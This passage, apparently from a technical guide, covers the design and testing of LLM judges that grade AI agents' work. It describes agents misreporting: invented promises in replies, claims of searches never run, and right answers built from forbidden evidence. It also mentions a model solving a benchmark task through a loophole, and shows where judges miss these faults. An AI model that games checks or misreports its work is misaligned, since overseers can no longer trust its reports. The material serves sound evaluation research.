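A judge can assess each criterion in a separate call or assess them all in one. The main argument for separate calls is that, in a single call, one verdict can influence the next. People who rate several qualities of the same work tend to let their impression of one affect their ratings of the others, which psychologists call the halo effect, and researchers have found related effects in LLM judges. A judge that has just failed the invented booking on its date might be more likely to fail it on the price.

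A single call costs less because the judge processes each conversation only once. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark built from real user chats in Brazilian Portuguese, collects all its yes-or-no verdicts in one call for this reason.

Older and smaller judges usually do worse when they decide several criteria together. When Huynh and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether outputs followed instructions, its agreement with people was τ = 0.464 when each criterion had a separate call and 0.167 when a single call covered them all. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 0.445 to 0.166. In the single calls, both models' answers leaned heavily towards "yes". The effect on essay scores was much smaller, and in a few cases GPT-4o agreed better with people when it scored all the criteria together.

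Zhang, Li and colleagues found the same leniency in Qwen2.5-3B, which passed more criteria when it judged them together in a single call, especially those in the first half of the rubric. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Across the two judges, the single call lowered accuracy in seven of the eight settings.

For newer judges, the effect of grouping criteria in one call seems to depend on how much they have to read. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* compared calls containing one criterion with calls containing up to five, checking six judges, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, against human labels. On research reports, which averaged about 7,000 tokens, grouping made little difference, and the small changes went in both directions. On records of coding agents, which averaged about 49,000 tokens, every judge did worse once a call contained four or five criteria,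 often by more than ten points. The evidence in those records is spread over many tool calls, edits and repairs, and a judge with five criteria has to find the evidence for all of them in one pass.

Rao and Callison-Burch found almost no difference between separate calls and a single call with the whole rubric on much shorter texts. Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash graded about 5,000 pairs of a text and a criterion, once with each criterion in a separate call and once with the whole rubric. On the nine sets combined, giving the judges the whole rubric raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points. Most of that gain came from the learner essays, and without them no judge's accuracy changed significantly.

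Luna still gave a different verdict on 24.3% of the pairs when it read the whole rubric, compared with 13.8% when it repeated identical whole-rubric requests. A developer who switches methods halfway through comparing two agents could therefore mistake a change in the judge for a change in the agents.

Using separate calls raises the cost, but by less than the increase in the number of calls. In the same experiments, separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much as whole-rubric calls for Luna and Gemini, and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. The ratio is probably higher for long records because the judge processes the record again for every criterion, though providers' discounts for repeated text reduce this effect. Grouping criteria also did the most damage on long records. Separate calls, or groups of two or three criteria, therefore seem best for long agent records, while a single call is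 worth considering for short material.

### Adding the verdicts up

Some benchmarks collect only an overall score from the judge. In WildBench, a set of difficult tasks from real users, the judge reads a checklist as guidance and returns one score from 1 to 10. A designer who collects separate verdicts needs a rule for combining them.

The simplest overall score is the share of criteria that the work meets. *Prosa* calculates this share across its whole benchmark, so a question with 20 criteria counts four times as much as one with five. Equal weights also give trivial criteria as much influence as vital ones. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which agents review proposals for changes to large software projects, uses unequal weights for this reason. In its example of a new rule for scheduling computing jobs, avoiding a deadlock should count for more than specifying which performance statistics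 to publish.

Autorubric uses this formula for the criteria that the judge has decided:

score = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / W₊

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and W₊ is the sum of the positive weights. The value vᵢ is 1 if the work meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. For ordinal and nominal criteria, the designer assigns each option a value between 0 and 1. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1.

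A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and the work loses points if the fault is present. If a rubric has only negative weights, the score starts at 1 and falls with each fault.

Negative weights can stop C4 from rewarding an agent that books nothing. If C4 is worded as "The booking contains a paid extra that the user did not request" and has a weight of −2, an agent that adds a seat loses points and an agent that does nothing gains none.

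Suppose the designer keeps the original wording of C4 and gives C1 a weight of 3, C2 to C5 a weight of 2 each, and C6 a weight of 1, for a total of 12. If the agent books the cheapest refundable fare within the price limit, adds no extras and reports the purchase correctly, but books the wrong day, it fails only C1 and scores 9/12 = 0.75.

The original booking, with its €18 seat and misstated price, would also score 0.75 if a reviewer found that the fare was the cheapest, because C4 and C6 together have the same weight as C1. But the original booking lets the user fly on the right day, unlike the one in the hypothetical run.

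### Criteria that must be met

A larger weight for C1 doesn't solve this. The wrong-day run would score below 0.5 only if C1's weight were above 9. Then every booking on the right route and day would score above 0.5, even if it failed all the other criteria.

The designer needs a **must-pass criterion**, which fails the whole run if the agent doesn't meet it, whatever the total. The weighted score can still rank the runs that pass, or show how close the others came. In the booking, C1 to C4 are natural must-pass criteria because the user stated each as a condition. C5 is more debatable, since a fare €2 above the cheapest is a much smaller failure than a flight on the wrong day. Under this rule, the wrong-day run fails because of C1 and the original booking fails because of C4.

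However, one mistaken verdict can now fail a good run. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that an agent has met, and its errors are independent. With four must-pass criteria, it would fail 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%, of flawless runs. With all six, it would fail about 17%. Designers should therefore make only indispensable requirements must-pass, and use code to check them where possible.

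### Process scores and outcome verdicts

The booking rubric is also unfair to an agent when something outside its control prevents the booking. Suppose an agent finds the right fare, but the airline's website requires a login that the user never provided, so the agent explains this and stops. It would pass C4 and perhaps C6, for a score of at most 3/12 = 0.25, far below the 0.75 of the agent that bought a ticket for the wrong day.

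Rosset and colleagues avoid this by having the Universal Verifier return two results. The **process score** measures how well the agent carried out the parts of the task:

process score = points earned / points available

Both sums include only the criteria that apply to the case. The **outcome verdict** is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. In the paper's example, an agent finds the right product but meets a login wall before it can add the product to the cart. The agent gets full marks for process but fails on outcome.

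Combining the process score and the outcome verdict would lose information that a developer needs. When a run has a high process score but a failed outcome, this suggests that the developer should supply login details or choose another website rather than retrain the agent. An outcome verdict alone would not distinguish this run from one in which the agent bought the wrong product, and a process score alone would make it look like a success even though the user received nothing.

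The process score also requires the judge to separate obstacles from mistakes. Rosset and colleagues don't penalise an agent for login walls, sold-out items or businesses that have closed, but they do penalise it for choosing the wrong product, claiming success without evidence, or giving up after one failed attempt. If the airline in the invented case allowed bookings without a login and the agent never looked for that option, the agent should lose process points.

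Unrequested side effects count differently toward the two results. An agent that buys the right product but also adds a warranty loses some process points, depending on how serious the addition is, but it almost always fails on outcome. The €18 seat would probably have the same effect.

A designer can derive the outcome from must-pass criteria or, like Rosset and colleagues, have the judge decide it separately. Their question about a reasonable user leaves room for solutions that the rubric didn't anticipate, but it is vaguer than C1 to C4. They reduce the vagueness by assuming, for example, that most users would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6 but not for buying something they hadn't asked for. Must-pass criteria are easier to check and explain for a task with conditions as explicit as those of the booking. The separate question is more useful when the user's request doesn't make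 clear what would count as success.

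## What evidence each verdict needs

A judge can apply a good rubric and still reach the wrong verdict because it lacks a fact. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured the effect of missing evidence by changing only what a judge saw. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 checked claims from LLM-AggreFact, which people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a source document. Each model checked the claims with and without the document. The measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5.

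The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The two more expensive judges cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but even the lowest score with the document was far higher than the highest score without it.

In one of their examples, a user asked a system what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to tell, though one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge given only the reply flagged no problem in three separate runs, since a careful system should decline to guess. The same judge flagged the reply when it was also given the passages.

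### Six kinds of evidence

For an agent, the evidence package can contain the goal, the constraints, the full conversation, the tool results, the final state and an expected answer. The rubric can supply some of this instead. In the invented booking, C1 includes the date and C3 includes the price limit. But a developer who grades thousands of different bookings may prefer general criteria, such as "The flight is on the date the user asked for", and then the evidence package must include the details.

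The goal is what the user wanted to achieve, in this example the cheapest refundable flight from Lisbon to Berlin. Knowing the goal lets a judge detect work that looks fine but answers a different request, and avoid failing work that answers the right one. If the invented search results also included a non-refundable fare of €160, a judge that knew only that the user wanted a cheap flight would fail the agent for paying €231.

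Showing the judge the user's question has had modest effects on its grading of written answers. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), a Llama 3.1 8B judge compared 330 answers with expected answers, and adding the question raised its strict agreement with human graders from 50.0% to 54.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also given the question, reached 68.7%. In one of the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the question didn't help the judge find errors or avoid false alarms. The goal probably matters more when judging an agent's work, because a written answer often makes the question obvious and a database entry doesn't.

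Constraints limit how the agent may reach the goal. The user in the example set two, a total under €250 and no extras. The company that runs the agent may set others in a policy the user never sees, such as a ban on opening other customers' bookings. If the judge isn't given the no-extras constraint, it has no basis for objecting to the seat, because the €249 booking is within the price limit.

Missing constraints can also make a judge too strict. In the same experiment, stating the requirements reduced false alarms more than any other addition, by 3.59 complaints per error-free answer. A likely reason is that a judge without the requirements makes up its own.

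Such complaints make answers worse if a system acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had two small models revise their own answers to instructions whose constraints a program could check. The first versions met 84% of the constraints. Revisions based on complaints from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hadn't seen the instructions, met only 70%. When the models were told to revise without being given any complaints, their answers met 87%. A judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints did nearly as much damage as one that saw neither.

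A judge that has the constraints may still overlook them. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs by agents operating phone apps and had people label each run as a success or a failure. They then looked for runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge model, they found 78, and in 27 of these the judges had missed a constraint in the task, such as a request for the nearest parking lot.

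The judge needs the full conversation to see how the request changed. Without the user's second message, it wrongly fails the date. It also needs the turns in the middle. If the agent had asked whether to add a seat for €18 and the user had said yes, the seat would pass C4, but a judge with only the first message and the database entry would fail it.

Tool results are what the agent's calls returned, such as the list of fares. They let the judge check whether the agent's claims had any basis and whether its decisions were reasonable given what it knew. C5 depends on them, because without the search results the judge has only the agent's word that €231 was the cheapest refundable fare. With the file that has 20 of the 34 fares, the judge still can't tell whether the claim is true, but it can see that fares are missing.

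Tool results can also show what caused a failure. If the booking tool had returned a total of €231 and left out the seat, the agent would have repeated the tool's error. C6 would still fail, because the user would have received a wrong price, but the developer would need to fix the tool rather than the agent.

The final state reveals errors that the agent didn't report. Without the database entry, the judge is likely to pass both C4 and C6. It would also pass C3, but would be right only by luck, because it would compare the limit with €231 instead of €249. If the seat had cost €20, the same judge would have passed a booking of €251.

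A screenshot of the last screen is a poor substitute for checking the final state. Anthropic points to WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, which checks that an order exists in the site's own data instead of relying on the confirmation page. In the phone study, judges that saw only the last screenshot matched the human label in from 80.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 85.5% with Gemini 3 Flash. Giving the judges 48 screenshots from the whole run raised agreement by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also examined 48 runs that most methods got wrong when GPT-5-mini was the judge model. In 12, the judges had relied on the last screen and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. In another 7, the change that mattered wasn't visible on any screen.

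An expected answer lets a judge detect errors it couldn't find from the rest of the package. If someone had searched all 34 fares at the time of the booking and written down the cheapest refundable one, the judge could decide C5 despite the truncated file. But unlike the conversation or the database entry, an expected answer has to be written by a person or a model, and they can get it wrong.

### Evidence for each booking criterion

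| Criterion (invented case) | Evidence the judge needs | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| C1: Lisbon to Berlin on 13 May | Both user messages, unless the criterion states the date; route and date in the database entry | False fail if the second message is missing |
| C2: refundable fare | Fare conditions in the database entry, including the form of the refund | Pass on the agent's word |
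| C3: total under €250 | Fare, taxes, fees and extras in the database entry | Pass based on €231, right by luck |
| C4: no unrequested extras | Extras in the database entry; every turn in which the user could have agreed to one | False pass without the entry; possible false fail without the turns |
| C5: no cheaper refundable fare | All refundable fares at the time of booking, or an expected answer; the booked fare | A guess |
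| C6: truthful final reply | The agent's final reply; the database entry | False pass |

No criterion needs all the evidence. A judge that decides C2 in a separate call doesn't need the list of fares or the agent's reply, and extra material can lead to errors. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a plausible but wrong document in place of the real source, its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Search results left over from a different trip might have a similar effect on a judge grading the booking.

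### An experiment with known faults

Tests of judges usually rely on human labels, which are sometimes wrong. Mohammadi (2026) avoided these labels in *trajectory-judge* by creating runs whose faults were known in advance.

The setting was a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. A script produced 100 correct runs. In each one, it identified the customer, looked up the order, read the refund policy, checked whether the customer was eligible, paid the exact refund or passed the case to a person, and then replied. To make a faulty run, Mohammadi changed one step of a correct run and replayed the run so that every later tool result matched the change. Six types of fault, with 50 runs each, brought the total to 400 runs.

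The judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open-weight model far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. In one setup it read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. In the other it read the whole record and was instructed to check each step against the procedure.

| Fault | Does the reply change? | Flagged by reply-only judge | Flagged by step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 100% |
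| Requests the policy for a product that doesn't exist | No | 34% | 100% |
| Pays a refund without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before resolving the case | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| None (100 correct runs) | n/a | 33% | 0% |

The first four results for the reply-only judge come from faults that leave the reply exactly as it was in the correct run, so the judge received the same text for both runs. These results therefore don't show partial success, even though the judge seems to catch a third of the minor faults and three quarters of the serious ones.

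Mohammadi's solution was to compare each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

For the invented promises, the reply-only judge flagged 25 of the 50 faulty runs but also 17 of the 50 originals, so its **paired discrimination** was 0.50 − 0.34 = 0.16. For the four faults that left the reply unchanged, it flagged the faulty runs and their originals equally often, so its paired discrimination was 0. A judge that had not seen any of the faults would have scored the same 34% to 76%.

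Those percentages differed because the kinds of request differed. The judge tended to flag replies that announced a refund, even when they were correct. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full refunds and 10 of 17 correct refunds with a restocking fee, but none of the 50 correct runs in which the order was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. An agent can skip the eligibility check before a refund, or refund the wrong amount, only when a refund is due, so Mohammadi had to put these faults into runs that the judge already tended to flag.

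The percentages changed when Mohammadi ran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model. The judge then flagged between 20% and 26% of the same four faults, but paired discrimination was still 0.

A developer can run the same kind of test on real work. In the flight example, the developer would take a correct booking, add an €18 seat to the database entry without changing the reply, and have the judge grade both versions. If the judge flags both or neither, it cannot detect the seat. The test also exposes judges that flag nearly everything. When told to check each step, Llama 3.1 8B caught 99% of the faults but also flagged all 100 correct runs.

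The step-checking Qwen judge did far better. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the correct runs, for a paired discrimination of 1.00. But with only 100 correct runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, about 40% of the judge's flags would be false.

### Why the step-checking judge missed invented promises

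To create an invented promise, Mohammadi added one of four claims to a correct reply: a replacement was on its way, the agent had cancelled a linked subscription, the customer's account had received a €10 voucher, or a courier would collect the item. No tool result supported any of these claims. The step-checking judge caught the voucher claim in all 8 runs that contained it, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. The reason for this difference is unclear.

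The judge had enough information to find the others. The record showed every action the agent had taken, and the procedure in the prompt required the reply to assert only what the tool results supported. In one run, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, but the judge checked the six steps, found each one in order and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

The judge mentioned the agent's reply in its explanations for 39 of its 41 misses, and in 11 it named the invented sentence and accepted it. It apparently checked whether the agent had replied, as the last step of the procedure required, without comparing the content of the reply with the record. That comparison may also be harder than the others, because the judge has to notice that an action, such as cancelling a subscription, is missing from the record, whereas a refund of the wrong amount appears there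 next to the correct amount.

Mohammadi also tested a majority vote over three answers from the same model, but it didn't help much. On 32 of the 42 promises that the vote missed, the model hadn't flagged the run in any of its three answers.

The €231 in the invented booking is the same kind of error, a claim in the reply that the evidence doesn't support. C6 covers this error directly, and in a separate call the judge would check only C6. This is a plausible remedy, but Mohammadi didn't test a separate check of the reply.

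### Changing the view and the instruction separately

The two Qwen judges differed both in what they saw and in what they had to do. In a follow-up experiment, Mohammadi tested all four combinations, this time with 141 correct runs so that every faulty run had its original:

| The judge saw | Its task | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, invented promises | Correct runs flagged |
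|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0.00 | 0.14 | 22.7% |
| Request and reply | Check each step | −0.01 | 0.18 | 15.6% |
| Whole record | Judge the reply | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0% |
| Whole record | Check each step | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0% |

Judges without the record couldn't detect faults that left the reply unchanged, whatever their instructions. Instructions also affected what a judge with the record reported. When told to assess only the reply, it caught all 100 refunds that were the wrong amount or lacked an eligibility check, but only 32 of the 50 requests for a nonexistent product and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. Those last two faults didn't affect the refund, so the instruction gave the judge little reason to report them.

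The difference between 0.26 and 0.18 for the invented promises could be due to chance, and neither instruction solved the problem. Qwen2.5 14B may have been too weak for this check, or both prompts may have been wrong for it. A stronger judge might well do better, but finding out would require a test like this one.

Faults made by real agents are also harder to catch than faults added to a script. Mohammadi had the same Qwen model act as the agent on 60 requests, and a rule-based program found 13 faulty runs, in all of which the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13. The 7 it missed ended with replies that read as if the agent had resolved the case, whereas none of the early stops Mohammadi had created ended that way. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the program had passed, compared with 4 for the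 step-checking judge.

A developer who adds the database entry to the evidence package should also write a criterion that tells the judge to use it, such as "Check that the reply agrees with the database." The judge can't apply this criterion without the entry, but if it is asked only to grade the agent's steps, it may never compare the entry with the reply.

### Reading the final state with code

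If a criterion depends on an exact fact in the final state, a program can often read that fact directly. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with an LLM judge. Its benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, each with code that inspects files, settings and databases after the agent finishes. People graded 120 completed runs. The code's verdict matched theirs on 113 runs, and the LLM judge's verdict matched theirs on 95.

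The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence, and examined the screenshots from those steps. It could request more screenshots. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where agreement was 97.3% for the code and 92.2% for the judge. But a task passes only if every item passes, so a single mistake can change the task's verdict.

In one example, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two neighbouring spreadsheet cells but typed both words into one. The correct and incorrect results look nearly the same in a screenshot, but the code reads each cell separately. In another example, the evidence of failure was an error message in a terminal window and a missing output file. A screenshot shows only the visible part of the terminal.

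These examples suggest that the judge lost mainly because it had worse evidence. The experiment doesn't show how well the judge would have done with the spreadsheet cells' contents as text. The selection of tasks also favoured the code, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks with criteria that code couldn't reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes.

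The code made mistakes too. For the photo program darktable, the code looked for tags in a database where the program no longer stored them, so it failed 4 of 10 criteria that the agent had met. Wei and colleagues used an LLM judge to find such errors. They ran an agent on 450 simple tasks, and the judge and the code disagreed on 159. The code was wrong in 76 of these, and an automatic procedure repaired 68 of those errors. The repairs raised the code's agreement with people on the 120 graded runs from 85.2% to 94.1%. Without them, its lead over the judge would have been about 6 points instead of 15.

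For the invented booking, code can decide C1 to C4 without an LLM. C6 needs the LLM judge because the agent can state the total in many ways, but code could extract the true total from the database so that the judge would only have to compare it with the reply.

### Right answers from evidence the agent may not use

An agent can leave a perfect final state and still have broken the rules. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) calls an answer "state-invalid correct" if it is true but the agent reached it from evidence it wasn't allowed to use, or without making the searches that would justify it. For example, an agent asked what an employee could have known on 5 March might rely on a document from 12 March. Another might use a sales record to answer an engineer who has no access to sales data. A third might search only one of the places where an incident report could be, and correctly say that nobody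 wrote one.

If the booking agent had found the cheapest fare by opening another customer's booking, the flight, price and reply could all be correct, and the run would pass C1 to C6. To catch the violation, the judge would need a seventh criterion about access, along with the record of the agent's tool calls and the company's access rules. To judge what someone knew at a certain time, it would also need the date of each document.

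Flynt tested agents in a simulated company. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to find out whether a colleague had been involved in creating a page in the company's documentation on a certain day. It answered that no such page existed, although it had never opened the page. Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, which saw only the question and the answer, scored this answer 0.9 and 0.85 out of 1. Kimi-K2.6 praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date", which the judge could not verify.

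This case illustrates that judges may credit an agent with a search because it says it ran one. The answer was wrong, though, so the case doesn't directly measure how judges treat right answers with impermissible evidence. If a right answer reads the same whether or not the agent broke the rules, a judge that sees only the answer can't tell which happened, as with the unchanged replies in Mohammadi's experiment.

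Flynt concludes that code should replace the LLM judge for such checks. That is reasonable when the access rules, dates and required searches are machine-readable, since comparing a document's date with a cut-off takes no judgment. Preparing that material is harder. Flynt's software drafts it by observing one run of the agent, and a person then has to add any rule or search that the run did not involve.

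### When an expected answer helps

Comparing an answer with a correct one is often easier than solving the task, so an expected answer is most useful when the judge couldn't solve the task itself. Without one, judges tend to accept wrong answers, according to research cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026).

Kumar and colleagues found that giving judges an expected answer helped on questions with a single correct answer, but not on news summaries. Judges given only a correct reference summary had a balanced accuracy of 0.552, about the same as the 0.565 they scored with neither the summary nor the article. Adding the reference summary to the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article alone. Two good summaries of an article can include different facts, so a judge may treat a fact as an error because the reference summary leaves it out.

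This suggests that an expected answer should include only what every good result shares. A reference for the invented booking could list the required facts: Lisbon to Berlin, 13 May, refundable, no extras. If a designer supplied a complete sample booking with a particular airline and a 9:15 departure, the judge might fail an agent that chose an equally cheap flight at noon.

A complete sample solution is still useful for testing the graders. Anthropic recommends writing one for each task and checking that it passes every grader, which shows that the task is solvable and the graders work. If a strong model fails a task in every one of many attempts, Anthropic thinks the task is most likely broken.

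### When the expected answer is wrong

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, studied how judges grade when the expected answer is wrong. They took questions from four collections and replaced the correct answers with random answers of the same type in one version and plausible mistakes in another. Thirteen judges then assessed whether an answer matched the expected answer they had been given. Some of the graded answers agreed with the original and others with the replacement.

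The table shows how often four of the judges gave the verdict that followed from the expected answer. The questions were about science, and the replacements were random.

| Judge | Original expected answer | Wrong expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Most of the lost accuracy came from judges rejecting answers that matched the wrong expected answer. The judges seem to have relied instead on what they had learned in training. When the replacement agreed with what a judge had learned, the judge's accuracy hardly fell. The drop was also smaller for questions about facts that change quickly, which models tend to learn less firmly.

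Changing the prompt helped only partly. A more direct instruction to follow the expected answer cut GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Having it reason before answering increased the loss to 66.2 points for random replacements but reduced it from 22.0 to 17.8 for plausible ones.

Lee and colleagues count every departure from the expected answer as an error, because the judges were told to follow it. Whether a developer wants a judge to do so depends on whether the expected answer or the judge is more likely to be right. If the expected answer is newer than the judge's training data, the judge should follow it, but if the expected answer is wrong, a judge that follows it will fail correct work. GPT-5 followed even absurd expected answers in nearly all cases, so with a judge like that, almost all mistakes in the expected answers will affect the results.

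In the invented booking, even GPT-4o would probably follow a wrong expected answer, because the date of this user's trip isn't in any model's training data. If the writer had missed the change of date and entered 12 May, the judge would fail every agent that booked the right day. A judge that also has the conversation could detect the contradiction, and it could be instructed to send such cases to a person.

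### When the expected answer is too narrow

A correct reference answer can still cause false fails if it leaves out other correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* found that judges given only a reference answer score correct answers low when the reference omits them. Averaging several judges doesn't remove this error, because they all use the same incomplete reference.

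A related problem is how much detail the judge should require. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. Both had the official answers, and they agreed in 88.3% of cases. In 10.8% of cases the judge failed an answer that people accepted, and in 0.9% it passed one that they rejected. This means it failed 15% of the answers that people accepted and passed about 3% of those they rejected. It sometimes failed answers that were consistent with the official answer but less specific. Part of this disagreement may come from the instructions, since an official answer doesn't show which of its details are required. A borderline rule could state which details an answer needs to pass.

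Numbers need the same treatment. The CORE-Bench grader that rejected 96.12 required every digit of the expected answer to match. Other tasks in that benchmark had ambiguous instructions, and some involved randomness that made the expected number impossible to reproduce exactly. Anthropic doesn't break down the rise in Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 95%, so it's unclear how much of it came from the expected answers. The booking rubric prevents false fails like the rejection of 96.12 by accepting rounding to the nearest euro under C6.

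The narrowest references allow only one solution, like the target for the τ²-bench flight booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 solved through a loophole. Mohammadi deliberately produced a similar failure. The rule-based program in the refund experiment missed all 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice instead of reading the policy. An additional rule requiring the script's exact sequence of steps caught all 50 and flagged none of the 100 correct runs.

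When the Qwen model was the agent, the same rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the program had passed. In 25 of them, the agent had handed the case to a person more than once, which the script never did. A looser rule that allowed extra steps still flagged 17 runs because the agent hadn't checked eligibility before handing over the case. The procedure requires that check before a refund, so whether these 17 runs were faulty is debatable. The exact rule had looked perfect at first because all 100 correct runs came from the script that the rule copied. Runs that resemble the reference can't show what it leaves out, so a developer should test an expected answer on successful runs by several agents.

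## Selecting and fetching evidence from long records

An agent's record can run to hundreds of steps, and the fact that decides a verdict may appear in only one of them. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a phone agent that chose a park even though a map on its screen had shown a closer one 18 steps before the end of the run. The agent's answer read well, and two of three judges passed it.

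A judge that sees only the last few screens cannot catch this mistake, and one that sees every screen has to notice one map among all the others. Shortening the record may therefore remove the decisive step, while supplying all of it may make that step easy to miss. The invented booking is short enough to read in full, but if the user had spent 60 messages discussing hotels before changing the flight date, an excerpt could easily omit the change, and a judge reading the whole conversation could overlook it.

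### Three ways to choose screenshots

The problem is acute for agents that operate websites, because most of the evidence is in screenshots. Rosset and colleagues compare three judges that choose screenshots differently.

By default, the WebVoyager judge receives at most the last 30 screenshots, along with the agent's final answer but not the full list of actions. WebJudge extracts the key points of the task, scores each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It receives the full list of actions but not the final answer, which may contain false claims. The Universal Verifier ranks the screenshots separately for each criterion and receives both the actions and the final answer.

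Ranking screenshots separately for each criterion matters when one criterion has many relevant screenshots and another has few. In one task, an agent had to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. Most of the early screenshots scored 6 or more out of 10 for identifying the product and almost nothing for buying it. The last screenshot scored 0 for identifying the product and 10 for buying it. A single ranking could fill the selection with magazine pages and leave out the purchase screenshot, which a separate ranking for buying would include.

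### The Universal Verifier step by step

The Universal Verifier works as follows:

1. A model writes the rubric and then scores the run a first time, using only the text of the agent's actions and answer.
2. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion. This takes one call per screenshot, and a small model can do it.
3. The software keeps the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, up to five in the paper's example. If two tie, it prefers the later one, which probably shows more current information.
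4. A model describes what each chosen screenshot shows about the criterion.
5. The model uses these descriptions to decide which conditional criteria apply and to correct any false assumptions in the rubric.
6. It scores the whole rubric again, this time with the screenshot evidence, which overrides the agent's claims.
7. Further calls look for unrequested side effects and decide the outcome.
8. A last call classifies each failure and finds the step where it happened.

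The first scoring omits screenshots to catch unfounded claims. Rosset and colleagues found that a judge with screenshots may use them to fill in support for a claim the agent made without any basis. A difference between the two scores flags such a claim for closer inspection. In one case, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%.

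With this method, a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 model calls, 47 of them only to score relevance. Those 47 can run in parallel, so the delay grows more slowly than the number of calls.

### Tests on 140 and 106 labelled runs

Rosset and colleagues tested the three judges on runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. In-house experts labelled 140 runs and outside annotators labelled 106. The table compares the judges' outcome verdicts with those labels. It gives false passes as a share of the runs that people failed, and false fails as a share of the runs that people passed.

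| Judge | Model | κ (140 runs) | False passes | False fails | κ (106 runs) | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

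The Universal Verifier made few false passes, but it rejected about three in ten successful runs in both sets. That may be acceptable when a developer is choosing runs to train on, since discarding a good run usually does less harm than accepting a bad one, but it is a serious flaw when measuring how often an agent succeeds.

Switching the older judges to GPT-5.2 made them stricter. On the 140 runs, WebVoyager's false passes fell by 35 points, while its false fails rose by 20. WebJudge's false fails rose so much that its kappa dropped from 0.44 to 0.33. On the 106 runs, however, both judges' kappas improved.

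Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design rather than its model. Their tests with older models support this. On the 140 runs, the Universal Verifier reached a kappa of 0.53 with GPT-4o and 0.59 with o4-mini, well above WebVoyager and WebJudge with the same models. But the Universal Verifier also has a rubric and scores each run twice, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from choosing screenshots for each criterion.

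The false-fail rate also depends on which model does the scoring. With the same rubrics, GPT-5.2 failed 28% of the successful runs and passed none of the failed ones. GPT-5.1 failed 14% of the successful runs but passed 12% of the failed ones. Its kappa was 0.74, compared with 0.68 for GPT-5.2.

Both sets of labels probably make the Universal Verifier look more accurate than it is. Its developers used the 140 runs to improve it, and the annotators finalized their labels for the 106 runs after seeing its verdicts. Against the labels the annotators gave before seeing the verdicts, its kappa was 0.39 and it marked 62% of the successful runs as failures. Judging from the rates in the table, only about 17 of the 106 runs counted as successes, so a single run changes the false-fail rate by about six percentage points.

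### Giving a newer model the whole record

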